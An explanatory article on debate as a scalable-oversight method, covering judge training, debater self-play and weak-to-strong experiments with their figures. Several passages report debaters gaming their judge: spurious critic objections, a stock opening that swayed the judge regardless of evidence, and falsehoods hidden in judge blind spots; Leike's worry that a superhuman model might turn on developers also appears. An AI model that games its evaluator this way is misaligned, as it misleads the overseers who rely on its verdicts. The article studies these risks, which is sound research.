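# Training on debate outcomes: whether it generalises to harder questions and stronger models

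## What is trained on a debate, and what it is asked to generalise to

Debate is a procedure for supervising AI systems. Two models argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, either a person or another model, decides which of them wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a training method. The judge's verdict serves as the reward, so over many debates the models shift towards whatever wins. Developers can also have finished models debate just to get a better answer, without training them on the verdict.

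Debate is used because training needs a grade for each output, and grades are not always available. A program can grade school arithmetic by comparing the output with the known answer. In other tasks, a person could not produce the answer but can recognise a good one. But in some tasks, such as writing a very long program or a subtle scientific argument, a person can study the finished work and still miss a flaw. If people grade such work by how it looks, the model learns to make its work look right. Debate adds an opponent that is rewarded for pointing out flaws, so the judge only has to decide whether they are real.

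Nobody can confirm that the training worked on these tasks, so researchers run their experiments on questions with known answers and hope that the results extend to harder questions and to models more capable than the judge.

### From question to verdict

In the simplest version, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then decides which debater said the most true and useful things, and that debater wins while the other loses. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A debater that now switched to Hawaii would lose, because switching concedes the point. The debate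 can stay short because it follows a single line of argument instead of listing everything for and against both places.

Debate might let a judge settle a question it could not answer alone. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are below 2ⁿ, which is more than the judge can count. The debater must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and the opponent says which. They then split that half in the same way, and after about n rounds the dispute is over whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues prove a more general result: with perfect play and a judge limited to polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the question's length), debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the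 class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Without an opponent's help, a judge inspecting an answer can settle only problems in NP, a class most computer scientists believe to be much smaller.

Real debaters play imperfectly, and most disputes cannot be split in half. For debates in ordinary language, the proposal therefore depends on the empirical claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Where that claim is false, training on verdicts rewards debaters for lying more skilfully.

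Experimenters have mostly used two arrangements. In the first, they assign each debater an answer to defend. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) had two people defend rival answers, one of them correct, to reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they chose to quote. After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. In the second arrangement, a proposer gives its own answer and a critic argues that the answer is wrong. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used this form for mathematics problems. It sampled the judge model eight times per debate and scored each side by its share of the votes, so if six votes favour the proposer, it receives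 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Researchers need a comparison without an opponent to learn whether the opponent adds anything. Michael and colleagues used consultancy, which *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) describes as the usual baseline in debate experiments. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one of the two answers, and half the time it is the wrong one. The expert gets twice the space per turn, so the judge reads as much text per round as in a debate. Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. The difference disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

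This kind of consultancy is a deliberately harsh stand-in for ordinary training on human ratings. In ordinary training, nobody tells the model to defend a falsehood, but it may drift into saying whatever raters like. Kenton and colleagues used a milder comparison, in which the unopposed model chooses its own answer. That model can be right well over half the time, so it is probably harder to beat. A gain over one kind of consultant is therefore only weak evidence of a gain over the other.

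### The judge, the debaters and the student

A debate can supply training for three different models, and success on harder questions means something different for each.

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* trained a judge model to predict the correct answer to questions about a story it could not read, using pairs of arguments about the story. The judge should learn how to weigh arguments, since the facts of one story don't help with the next. Generalising to harder questions would mean that its verdicts still match the truth when the arguments are subtler and the debaters more skilled than any it met in training. A judge that had only learned to favour the side with more quotations might do well for a long time, then fail when a dishonest debater quoted just as much.

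Training the debaters requires only the judge's verdicts, not correct answers. Kenton and colleagues kept the judge frozen and used the ground truth only for measurement. Here success means that the proposer's own answer is right, because that answer is what users will eventually get. Irving and colleagues note that after training one can stop once the debaters have stated their answers. Win rate is a poor measure of this success, because a debater can also raise it by exploiting the judge's errors, which is called judge hacking. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which the proposer grew more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. When experimenters assign the sides, the debaters have no answer of their own to score. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training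 Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained both debaters and a judge in that setting, so they measured success by the accuracy of the verdicts.

The remaining option is to train a strong student that never debates. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Sang and colleagues (2024) had two auxiliary models argue for and against a proposed answer to a science question over several rounds. A weak teacher model read their final explanations and labelled the answer right or wrong, and the strong student trained on those labels. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike (2023) suggested a related method in which the strong model learns to extend human verdicts to new debates. The student succeeds if it becomes more accurate than its teacher's labels and remains more accurate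 on harder questions.

A flawed judge probably does less damage in this last role, because its mistakes enter the labels only once and the student may not copy them. In reinforcement learning, the same judge scores the debater repeatedly, and training rewards the debater for every judging mistake it happens to find.

### Two kinds of generalisation

Easy-to-hard generalisation means that a model stays accurate on questions harder than those it was trained on. Weak-to-strong generalisation means that a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels becomes more accurate than that supervisor.

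The standard experiment for the latter comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The authors, then at OpenAI, wanted to study people supervising superhuman models before any such models existed, so they put a small model in the place of the person. Their design has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers, then have it label questions it has not seen. This is the weak teacher.
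2. Fine-tune a large model on those labels, errors included. This is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune the same large model on correct answers instead. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5, so the student has recovered half the gap. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. In an image-recognition experiment by Burns and colleagues, the teacher scored 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the ceiling was 74.9%, for a PGR of about 0.42.

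On 22 language benchmarks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. They usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, a task much closer to real practice.

Burns and colleagues favour the explanation that a student can beat its teacher because a large pretrained model already has most of the ability, and the labels merely point to the task. How much the student improves then depends largely on whether it can reproduce the teacher's mistakes. In one synthetic test, students trained on labels with random errors were far more accurate than the labels. When the errors followed a pattern that the student could imitate exactly, it hardly improved on the teacher. In the extreme case, the researchers wrote the teacher's answer into every question, and average PGR fell from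 around 0.2 to almost nothing. This is a problem for the analogy with human supervisors, since future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say.

PGR also depends on which accuracy is used as the floor. Suppose the student in the 60–70–80 example already scored 68% before any training. PGR is still 50%, but the weak labels added only two points. On chess puzzles, some students with much weaker teachers even ended up below the same model with no fine-tuning. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) measures from the untrained strong model for this reason. Kenton and colleagues use a different floor, the best accuracy of their unopposed model (72.6%). Debate reached 74.7% against a ceiling of 77.3%, which gives their figure of 45%. The judge model alone solves 66.7% of the same problems, and using that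 as the floor would give a PGR of about 76%.

Someone supervising a superhuman model would want both kinds of generalisation, but either can occur without the other. Hase and colleagues gave Mixtral, an open language model, ten correctly answered third-grade questions as examples, and it did almost as well on college questions as it did with college examples. This was easy-to-hard generalisation without a weak teacher, because every label was correct. The chess experiments of Burns and colleagues showed weak-to-strong generalisation without easy-to-hard generalisation. Large models trained on a smaller model's choice of moves outperformed it on new puzzles from the same pool, at least when the gap in size was modest. But large models trained only on the correct moves for easy puzzles did no better on hard puzzles than before training.

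Writers disagree about what weak-to-strong generalisation is. Burns and colleagues introduce it as a phenomenon. Ansh, a researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, treats it as a family of techniques for getting more out of imperfect labels, alongside "scalable oversight" techniques such as debate, which improve the labels themselves. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* treats scalable oversight as one approach to weak-to-strong generalisation, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes weak-to-strong generalisation as a hypothesis. PGR measures the phenomenon, regardless of which technique produced it.

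### What counts as harder

There is no agreed scale of difficulty, and Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, suspect that this is one reason why studies of easy-to-hard generalisation contradict each other. The main measures in use are these:

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| School grade | The level at which pupils could normally answer | Hase and colleagues: grades 3–5 easy, grade 8 hard |
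| Time needed | Compare hurried with unhurried people | Michael and colleagues: most readers fail with 45 seconds, all succeed with no limit |
| Human success | Rate chess puzzles by which players solve them | Burns and colleagues: hard above a rating of 2000 |
| Model size | Find the smallest model that reliably succeeds | Burns and colleagues, on language tasks |
| Model failures | Pool the results of thousands of models | Kordi and colleagues |

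Kordi and colleagues calculate the pooled measure with a formula from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−β)), so a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time. They fitted the abilities and difficulties to the published results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks. The fitted difficulties correlate only weakly with the human measures. For example, the number of reasoning steps has a correlation of 0.49 with fitted difficulty on grade-school word problems, but −0.08 on competition mathematics.

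In debate, how hard questions are for humans determines which ones people can label reliably, and how hard they are for the model determines how far it has to generalise from its training. Going from third-grade to college questions may be a large increase in difficulty for humans but a small one for the model.

Testing a trained model on harder questions is one of three ways to check whether its training generalises. The least demanding test uses new questions of the same kind. Kenton and colleagues split their mathematics problems in half at random, which rules out memorised answers but leaves the difficulty unchanged. The second test uses harder questions on the same subject, and the third changes the subject. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a classifier that was trained only on school science to predict whether a model knows an answer, then tested on reading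 comprehension, common sense and arithmetic.

Training can generalise to harder problems without generalising in other ways. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), most methods that trained only on simple planning problems also improved performance on more complex ones, but the gains were close to zero or negative when the same procedures appeared in a different representation.

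Ansh would nonetheless bet on generalisation to a new subject over generalisation to harder questions. He argues that designing secure cryptography may be as hard as AI safety research, but people are much better at checking it, so one could train on cryptography with good labels and hope that the skill carries over. The Anthropic update proposes a similar test for debate. Researchers would train a judge and debaters together on several tasks with known answers, freeze the judge, and then train debaters on a task outside that pool. If the approach works, the frozen judge's verdicts on the new task should become reliable as the debaters' arguments improve.

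## Training the judge on questions with known answers

If a judge can learn to tell good arguments from bad ones on questions with known answers, it might keep doing so on questions nobody can check. Researchers at Anthropic and New York University (NYU) built a research agenda on this idea in 2023, which Samuel Bowman and Tamera Lanham wrote up. Bowman (2023) argued for the agenda in a talk to other safety researchers, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. He wanted reliable answers to factual questions that no person could otherwise answer, such as which molecules are worth trying against a new disease. He was willing to leave many of these questions unanswered, as long as people could trust the answers they did get.

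Under the agenda, a judge decides debates on questions with known answers and learns after each one whether it was right. The debaters train at the same time, with the judge's confidence as their reward. The judge reads the whole exchange. Nobody prescribes how the debaters should argue, so useful norms, such as ruling against a side that invents evidence, have to emerge from training. If neither side makes a full case, the judge can leave the question undecided.

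This approach is less powerful than the original proposal. In the debate about counting primes, the judge accepts a total it could never check, because the opponent failed to show that the count for either half was wrong. Bowman's judge would need a satisfactory argument for the total itself. He admits that the approach fails where the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge, for instance because it runs through an exponential number of cases. But the judge depends less on the opponent. When an audience member asked what happens if both debaters lack the right theory, so that neither raises the decisive objection, Bowman answered that the judge has to verify the evidence and the logic, and that a winning argument would often be close to a proof.

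In the strictest version of the plan, the judge's training ends before it is given any new questions. Michael and colleagues would rather train an AI judge on human verdicts and keep correcting it with more human verdicts as the subjects change and the debaters improve. They hope this will limit judge hacking and errors on unfamiliar subjects. It is probably safer, but the people judging a new subject may not have known answers either, in which case the method depends on their skill carrying over to that subject.

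### Why the skill might carry over

For this training to generalise, weighing arguments would have to be a more general skill than knowing answers, and the human debates at NYU give some reason to think it is. Judges differed a lot in ability: the best two were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time, compared with 84% overall. Many of the judges' mistakes would also be mistakes on any other subject. Michael and colleagues found that in 38% of the debates with a wrong verdict, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater. In 33%, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, before anyone could answer the argument that had just persuaded them. Judges who learn to avoid these mistakes in debates about science fiction should also get better at judging debates about chemistry.

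Other lessons may be useless for different kinds of questions. In 29% of the wrong verdicts, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition, and practice with misleading intuitions about stories probably doesn't help much with misleading intuitions about chemistry. The judges were also trying to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct, so it helped to know how the writers came up with their questions. That knowledge wouldn't help with an open scientific question, where no one has marked an answer as correct.

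Bowman worried that human judges might have blind spots that no amount of correction removes. An audience member objected that training rewards debaters for whatever sways the judge, so the best strategy might be to hide falsehoods in those blind spots. Bowman replied that only a small, heavily trained group would judge, and that a careful judge who is repeatedly fooled by the same fallacy will probably learn to resist it. If some flaws in human reasoning are too deep for that, he said, "none of this works". His reply assumes that judges find out when they were wrong. They can do so only on questions with known answers, so a fallacy that first appears on harder questions would go uncorrected.

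The agenda also needs debaters to supply what the judge lacks. In an early OpenAI experiment, debaters did this for a judge that had never trained on a debate. The judge was a classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time. Two debaters, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, then took turns revealing six pixels in total. With those six pixels, the classifier chose the true digit 88.9% of the time.

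Better debaters might help in the same way with arguments in words. In 46% of the wrong verdicts at NYU, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story well. But some knowledge may be hard to turn into an argument. Michael and colleagues mention experts' honed intuition and patterns a model has picked up from a very large number of examples.

Better debaters also defend falsehoods better, so true answers have to remain easier to defend as questions get harder. The hope is that a false answer conflicts with some evidence, which a capable opponent will find and show to the judge. On harder questions, the arguments tend to be longer and the conflict is easier to hide. In experiments by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, people defending the wrong answer could make long arguments in which nobody could confidently identify the faulty step.

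The agenda is most vulnerable on this last premise. If the false case is more convincing, the judge confidently reaches the wrong answer, whereas if the debaters merely fail to explain what they know, a careful judge leaves the question open. The NYU judges were right in only 88% of the debates in which they ended up at least 95% sure, so being able to stay undecided did not prevent confident errors, even on questions about short stories.

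### Radhakrishnan's experiment with Claude 2

Ansh Radhakrishnan tried the agenda on language models at Anthropic and described the results in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. Fine-tuned versions of Claude 2 served as both debater and judge. The questions came from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset that the NYU debaters had also used, with the answer choices cut from four to two. Only the debater could read the story. Radhakrishnan set aside 500 questions at random for testing and trained on the other 1,586.

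In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had often failed to engage with their opponents' arguments. Radhakrishnan therefore asked each side to write a single argument without seeing the other's, and to address the most obvious objections in it. A program checked whether each quotation appeared in the story and labelled it verified or unverified. The judge was told to trust only the verified ones.

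A round of training then went like this:

1. The debater model writes one argument for answer A and one for answer B.
2. The judge reads the question, the answers and both arguments, and produces a score for each answer. These scores are called logits, and the model converts them into probabilities.
3. The argument for A earns A's logit minus B's. The argument for B earns B's logit minus A's.
4. In some of the rounds, the judge also trains to predict the correct answer from the same arguments.

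The difference between the two logits is the logarithm of the odds the judge gives to A. If the judge gives A a probability of 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, so the argument for A scores about 1.4 and the argument for B about −1.4. This calculation doesn't use the correct answer, which affects the debater only through the judge, as the judge is being trained at the same time to recognise it. Radhakrishnan at first added a separate score for the general quality of each argument, but later found it unnecessary.

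He also trained a "blind" judge on the same questions. It saw the question and the two answers but no arguments. On the 500 held-out questions, accuracy developed as follows:

| Training step | Judge that reads the arguments | Blind judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

The blind judge started well above 50%, so Claude 2 could often guess the answer from the wording alone, or perhaps from having seen the stories in its original training. If the judge's training had only improved these guesses, the blind judge would have improved too. It didn't, presumably because it could only learn the answers to the training questions. The judge that read the arguments gained 4.6 points, so it probably learned something about using them that also worked on new questions. The gain is not large for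 a test of 500 questions, where an accuracy of around 75% has a margin of error of nearly four points either way. Using the same questions at every step makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

None of this tested harder questions. The held-out questions were a random sample from the same dataset, so they were about as difficult as the training questions and had the same sort of wrong answers. The arguments came from weaker and stronger versions of the debater the judge had trained with. The judge could have made the whole gain by learning what quotations for a true answer usually look like in QuALITY, which would not help it with a physics problem.

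The experiment also gave little support to the premise that stronger debaters help. According to Bowman, optimisation made the debaters more convincing by about 100 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, so an optimised debater should beat an unoptimised one about 64% of the time. Radhakrishnan found no strong effect on the judge's accuracy when both sides were stronger. The accuracies in the table average over debaters of every strength, each arguing against an equally strong copy of itself, so the gain came from training the judge. When one debater was much stronger than the other, accuracy fell sharply, though the drop was smaller for the judge from step 50.

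He trained the judge because of a problem in the first runs. When the judge was not learning, the debater learned to open its arguments for wrong answers with the same claim, that the other choice might appear correct at first glance but a closer look favoured its own. This swayed the judge regardless of the evidence. The problem went away once he trained the judge alongside the debater.

Using Claude 2 in place of a human judge also rested on an assumption. Bowman thought language models were probably a good proxy for people during training. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) later reported a difference between the two.

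### The proposed test on a new task

As a next step, Radhakrishnan planned to run the test mentioned earlier, with a frozen judge and a task from outside the training pool. The debater on this task would preferably not share weights with the one trained alongside the judge. Researchers would also know the answers to this task, but would use them only to score the judge's verdicts.

The test recreates the conditions in which the stock opening appeared, with a fixed judge and a debater rewarded for anything that sways it. Training had taught the judge to resist a trick it saw repeatedly. On the new task, the debater could find tricks the judge had never seen, and the judge would get no further training to correct it. A good result would therefore be stronger evidence than the gain on QuALITY. Interpreting it would also require knowing how well an untrained judge does on the new task and how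 well a judge does after training on that task directly, since the gap between the two is the most that the frozen judge could be expected to gain.

Even a success might not show that judging skill carries over to harder questions, because the proposal asks only for a different task. Bowman had in mind a subject "significantly harder and more alien" than those the judge had trained on, and he called it a big open question whether that works. For harder debates he suggested GPQA, a set of science questions written by people with PhD-level training. Scientists from other fields do poorly on them even after half an hour or more with Google. He thought the language models of 2023 were not good enough to debate these questions, since GPT-4 with search got only 39% right. This is no longer an obstacle, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) counts graduate-level science among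 the tasks at which models now succeed.

Nobody appears to have published results from the full test, though later work includes parts of it. Kenton and colleagues trained debaters against a frozen judge, but used only mathematics problems. *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) trained a judge on debates about videos already labelled as scams or not. To prepare the judge for unfamiliar arguments, it split the training videos in half and had a debater trained on one half argue about the other. The final test used new videos but the same task. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* covered only code and logic, and left open whether its results extend to subjects where no program can check the answer. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) tested whether fine-tuned judges still perform well on newer models' answers and on new questions, but those judges compared pairs of solutions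 and did not read debates.

### Training the debaters without correct answers

In 2024, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael at NYU tested whether a judge becomes more accurate because the debaters get better at winning, an effect that Radhakrishnan had looked for and not found. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* also used QuALITY and hid the story from the judge, but gave each debater a second speech to respond to the other side.

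The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on 851 debates and 760 consultancies from earlier studies, none of which involved the new debaters. It learned to predict the human judges' verdicts and confidence rather than the correct answers, and about 10% of those verdicts were wrong. Without this training, GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident, which made its probabilities a poor reward, and it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time even though half the consultants were defending the wrong answer. After fine-tuning, it was more accurate and its stated confidence was close to its actual accuracy. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) suspected that judging debates with discernment is unlike the tasks models are trained on, which would be another reason to train judges for it.

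The debater was a much smaller model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate 2,574 speeches by people and by GPT-4-Turbo, then improved through self-play. At each of its turns, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and the debate continued separately from each. The judge's final confidence in that side showed which speech had worked better. If confidence ended at C₀ after one speech and C₁ after the other, training pushed the model to prefer the first speech with probability

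P = 1 / (1 + e^−7(C₀ − C₁))

For example, P is about 0.8 when the confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, and 0.5 when they are equal. The formula does not use the correct answer. When a speech led to several endings, the researchers averaged the judge's confidence over them.

The test used 433 questions, leaving out any whose story also appeared in the training transcripts. Against other versions from the same training, the finished debater won 67% of its debates, while the version from before self-play won 31%. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the finished debater. The judge had not changed, so the speeches must have become more useful to it. They contained 96% more quoted text. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, convincing the judge 50% of the time instead of 36%, but the judge's accuracy did not improve. The consultants seemed to quote less as training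 went on, and almost all the quotes in their second speech were repeats.

The opponent's replies contributed less than one might expect. Averaged over the whole of training, judge accuracy was:

| What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| One consultant for each side, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| One consultant for each side, judged together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

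Hearing both sides therefore accounts for 7 points of the 9-point gap between a single consultant and a debate. Verdicts were also as accurate with one speech per side as with two, which suggests that the judge gained little from rebuttals. Training against an opponent still seems to have helped. When Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge one speech per side, it did better with debaters than with consultants for most of the second half of training, even though the format was identical.

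They also checked whether the debaters had only learned to exploit their particular judge. They had GPT-4o, which was not fine-tuned, judge the same debaters, and the win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so some of what the consultants learned probably worked only on the judge they had trained with.

The experiment also gives some limited evidence about harder questions. Arnesen and colleagues had the debater, as it was before self-play training, choose which answer it would rather defend. They counted a question as hard if it chose the wrong one, which happened 34% of the time. Debate verdicts were right on 82.5% of the easy questions and 65.7% of the hard ones. For single consultants the figures were 73.5% and 56.7%, so debate was ahead by about 9 points on both. For both easy and hard questions, accuracy also rose with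 the debaters' skill. This is mildly encouraging, because the benefits of debate were not limited to easy questions. But the debaters had trained on questions of all difficulties, so the experiment did not test easy-to-hard generalisation.

Hiding the story gives the debaters information that the judge lacks, but it is a poor imitation of a supervisor facing a more capable model, because the judge would have understood the story if it had been allowed to read it. In this experiment the judge was actually more capable than the debaters. Verified quotations also gave the judge facts that the debaters could not fake, and many subjects have no equivalent. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate beat having the judge answer directly when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but got mixed results on tasks without such a text. Longer debates on QuALITY would not help much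 because, as Bowman pointed out, the debaters would eventually quote the whole story.

In a talk later in 2024, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that models were still not very good at judging or debating. He expected debate to need as much human feedback and investment as companies already put into training chatbots on human ratings. He also pointed out that these studies had made the supervisor more accurate, while the goal is to make the trained model more accurate.

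## Training a strong model on labels that debate has improved

The verdicts in a debate can also serve as training labels for a stronger model. Jan Leike, who had worked on the weak-to-strong experiments at OpenAI, proposed this in December 2023, in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. People would judge a collection of debates. Developers would then fine-tune their most capable model to predict these verdicts, using whichever technique best helps a student model outperform its teacher. The fine-tuned model would judge new debates, and the debaters would train on its verdicts instead of the human ones.

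Debate and training a strong model on human verdicts should each make up for a weakness in the other. Debate should make human verdicts more accurate, but people can only judge so many debates, and they get some wrong. A strong model trained on their verdicts could judge as many debates as training requires, and it might not copy all their mistakes.

Leike had doubts about relying on such a judge, partly because OpenAI had not yet studied how well a model trained on weak labels holds up when other models are optimised against it. He also disliked having to take a "leap of faith on generalization", since developers would have to trust the judge untested on questions nobody can check. A superhuman model would probably know they were doing this, which makes it a natural moment to turn on them. He thought the technique could still be useful for checking models trained in other ways, or for getting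 by with fewer human labels.

Arnesen and colleagues came close to this design when they fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts and had it judge new debaters. But they wanted a usable reward for self-play, and were not testing whether a judge can become more accurate than the people it learned from. The experiments that explicitly combined debate with weak-to-strong generalisation did it differently:

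| | Leike's proposal | The later experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads the debates and supplies labels | People | A small model |
| What the strong model learns to predict | The verdict on a debate | Whether an answer is right |
| What the strong model reads afterwards | A new debate | A new question with a proposed answer |

The later design is easier to test, and its student can answer without a debate. But it gives no evidence about whether a strong model would judge new debates well. It also doesn't test Leike's worry about optimisation, because the labels are finished before the student starts training and no debater trains against the judge.

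### A teacher that could not use the arguments

The first attempt was *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, from a group at Beijing Jiaotong University. It used SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Each item paired a question with one proposed answer, and half of these answers were right, so guessing would score 50%.

The debaters were two copies of Qwen-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Sang and colleagues used the base version, which has not learned to follow instructions, and showed it a few examples of what to write. The teacher was a chat model from the same family with 1.8 billion parameters, and it had no training on SciQ. The procedure was:

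1. One debater explains why the answer is right and the other why it is wrong, without seeing each other's text.
2. In the second and third rounds, each debater rewrites its explanation after reading the other's latest one.
3. The teacher reads the latest pair of explanations and replies yes or no.
4. Another copy of Qwen-7B, the student, trains on 5,000 of these labels, half of them yes and half no.

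The researchers trained a student on the labels from each round, and ran a separate experiment in which Qwen-7B simply wrote background notes on the question for the teacher:

| What the teacher reads besides the question and answer | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| Debate, round 1 | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| Debate, round 2 | 66.2% | 82.2% |
| Debate, round 3 | 66.7% | 82.2% |
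| Background notes | 74.9% | 84.8% |

Debate did not help the students. Their accuracies with and without it are too close to tell apart, because a test set of 2,000 items has a margin of error of nearly two points either way. The teacher's drop of 3.4 points after the first round is probably real.

The background notes show that Qwen-7B could give the teacher useful information. So the problem was either in the debaters' arguments or in how the teacher used them. In one failure, hydrogen was the proposed answer to a question about what organic chemistry studies. Without a debate, the teacher correctly rejected it. The teacher accepted it after reading a debate in which one side said that hydrogen is the most abundant element in living organisms and the other said that organic compounds contain carbon.

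Sang and colleagues suspect that the teacher was too small to handle the long, two-sided text, and that the base models hadn't fully learned how to debate. They also suggest that debate may suit subjective questions better than scientific ones with definite answers. This last explanation is harder to believe, because the theoretical case for debate concerns questions with definite answers, and a later experiment reported a gain on SciQ.

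Larger judges can have the same trouble. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of a strong debater and a weaker judge on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. It compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own answer without a critic. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything does badly. Debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two.

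In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic's speech to read, taking the critic's word for its objection. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, so with only five pairs it is hard to separate the effect of these conditions from that of general ability. The experiment did not train a student on the labels, so it covers only the first half of the method.

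### Four teachers, each with its own debates

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained the teacher to read debates. They used Qwen-14B for the debaters and the student, and Qwen-7B for the teachers. Besides SciQ, they tested BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), CosmosQA (common-sense questions about short narratives) and AnthropicHH (people's preferences between chatbot replies). For each dataset they took up to 20,000 items and split them in half. The method then has five steps:

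1. Two copies of Qwen-14B debate each item for three turns. In the prompts for science questions, the first argues that the proposed answer is correct, the second argues that it is incorrect and lists flaws in the first argument, and the first replies.
2. The researchers repeat this with different random seeds until every item has four different debates.
3. They fine-tune four copies of Qwen-7B on the first half of the items, with the correct answers. Each copy reads its own set of debates alongside the items.
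4. These four teachers judge the second half. The average of their probabilities becomes the label, so if they give an answer 90%, 80%, 60% and 90%, the label is 80%.
5. A fresh copy of Qwen-14B, the student, trains on the labels.

Lang and colleagues describe adding debates only to the teachers' inputs, so the student presumably sees just the question and the proposed answer. Generating the debates takes a lot of compute. With four debates per item and three speeches per debate, 20,000 items require 240,000 speeches.

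In the results below, the ordinary student learned from a single Qwen-7B teacher that was given no debates. The ceiling is Qwen-14B trained on correct answers.

| Dataset | Teacher without debate | Ordinary student | Debate student | Ceiling | PGR, ordinary student | PGR, debate student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 44.1% | 76.5% |
| BoolQ | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 51.3% | 69.2% |
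| CosmosQA | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 30.4% | 56.5% |
| AnthropicHH | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 35.0% | 70.0% |

On SciQ, for example, the debate student's PGR is (92.6 − 90.0) / (93.4 − 90.0) = 2.6 / 3.4, or 76.5%. The debate student beat the ordinary student on all four datasets, by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points.

It also beat students trained with the confidence loss, a technique that Burns and colleagues had developed to stop students from copying their teacher's mistakes. Ordinary training moves the student's prediction towards the teacher's label. The confidence loss moves it towards a mixture of that label and the student's own opinion:

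target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's prediction, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the teacher gives an answer a 30% chance of being right and the student gives it 80%. The student's prediction rounds to 1, so with α = 0.5 the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. This target lowers the student's confidence but keeps it above 50%, whereas ordinary training would push it towards 30%. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, α rose over the first fifth of training from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. The cut-off for rounding was set so that half the predictions in each batch became 1, rather than fixed at 50%.

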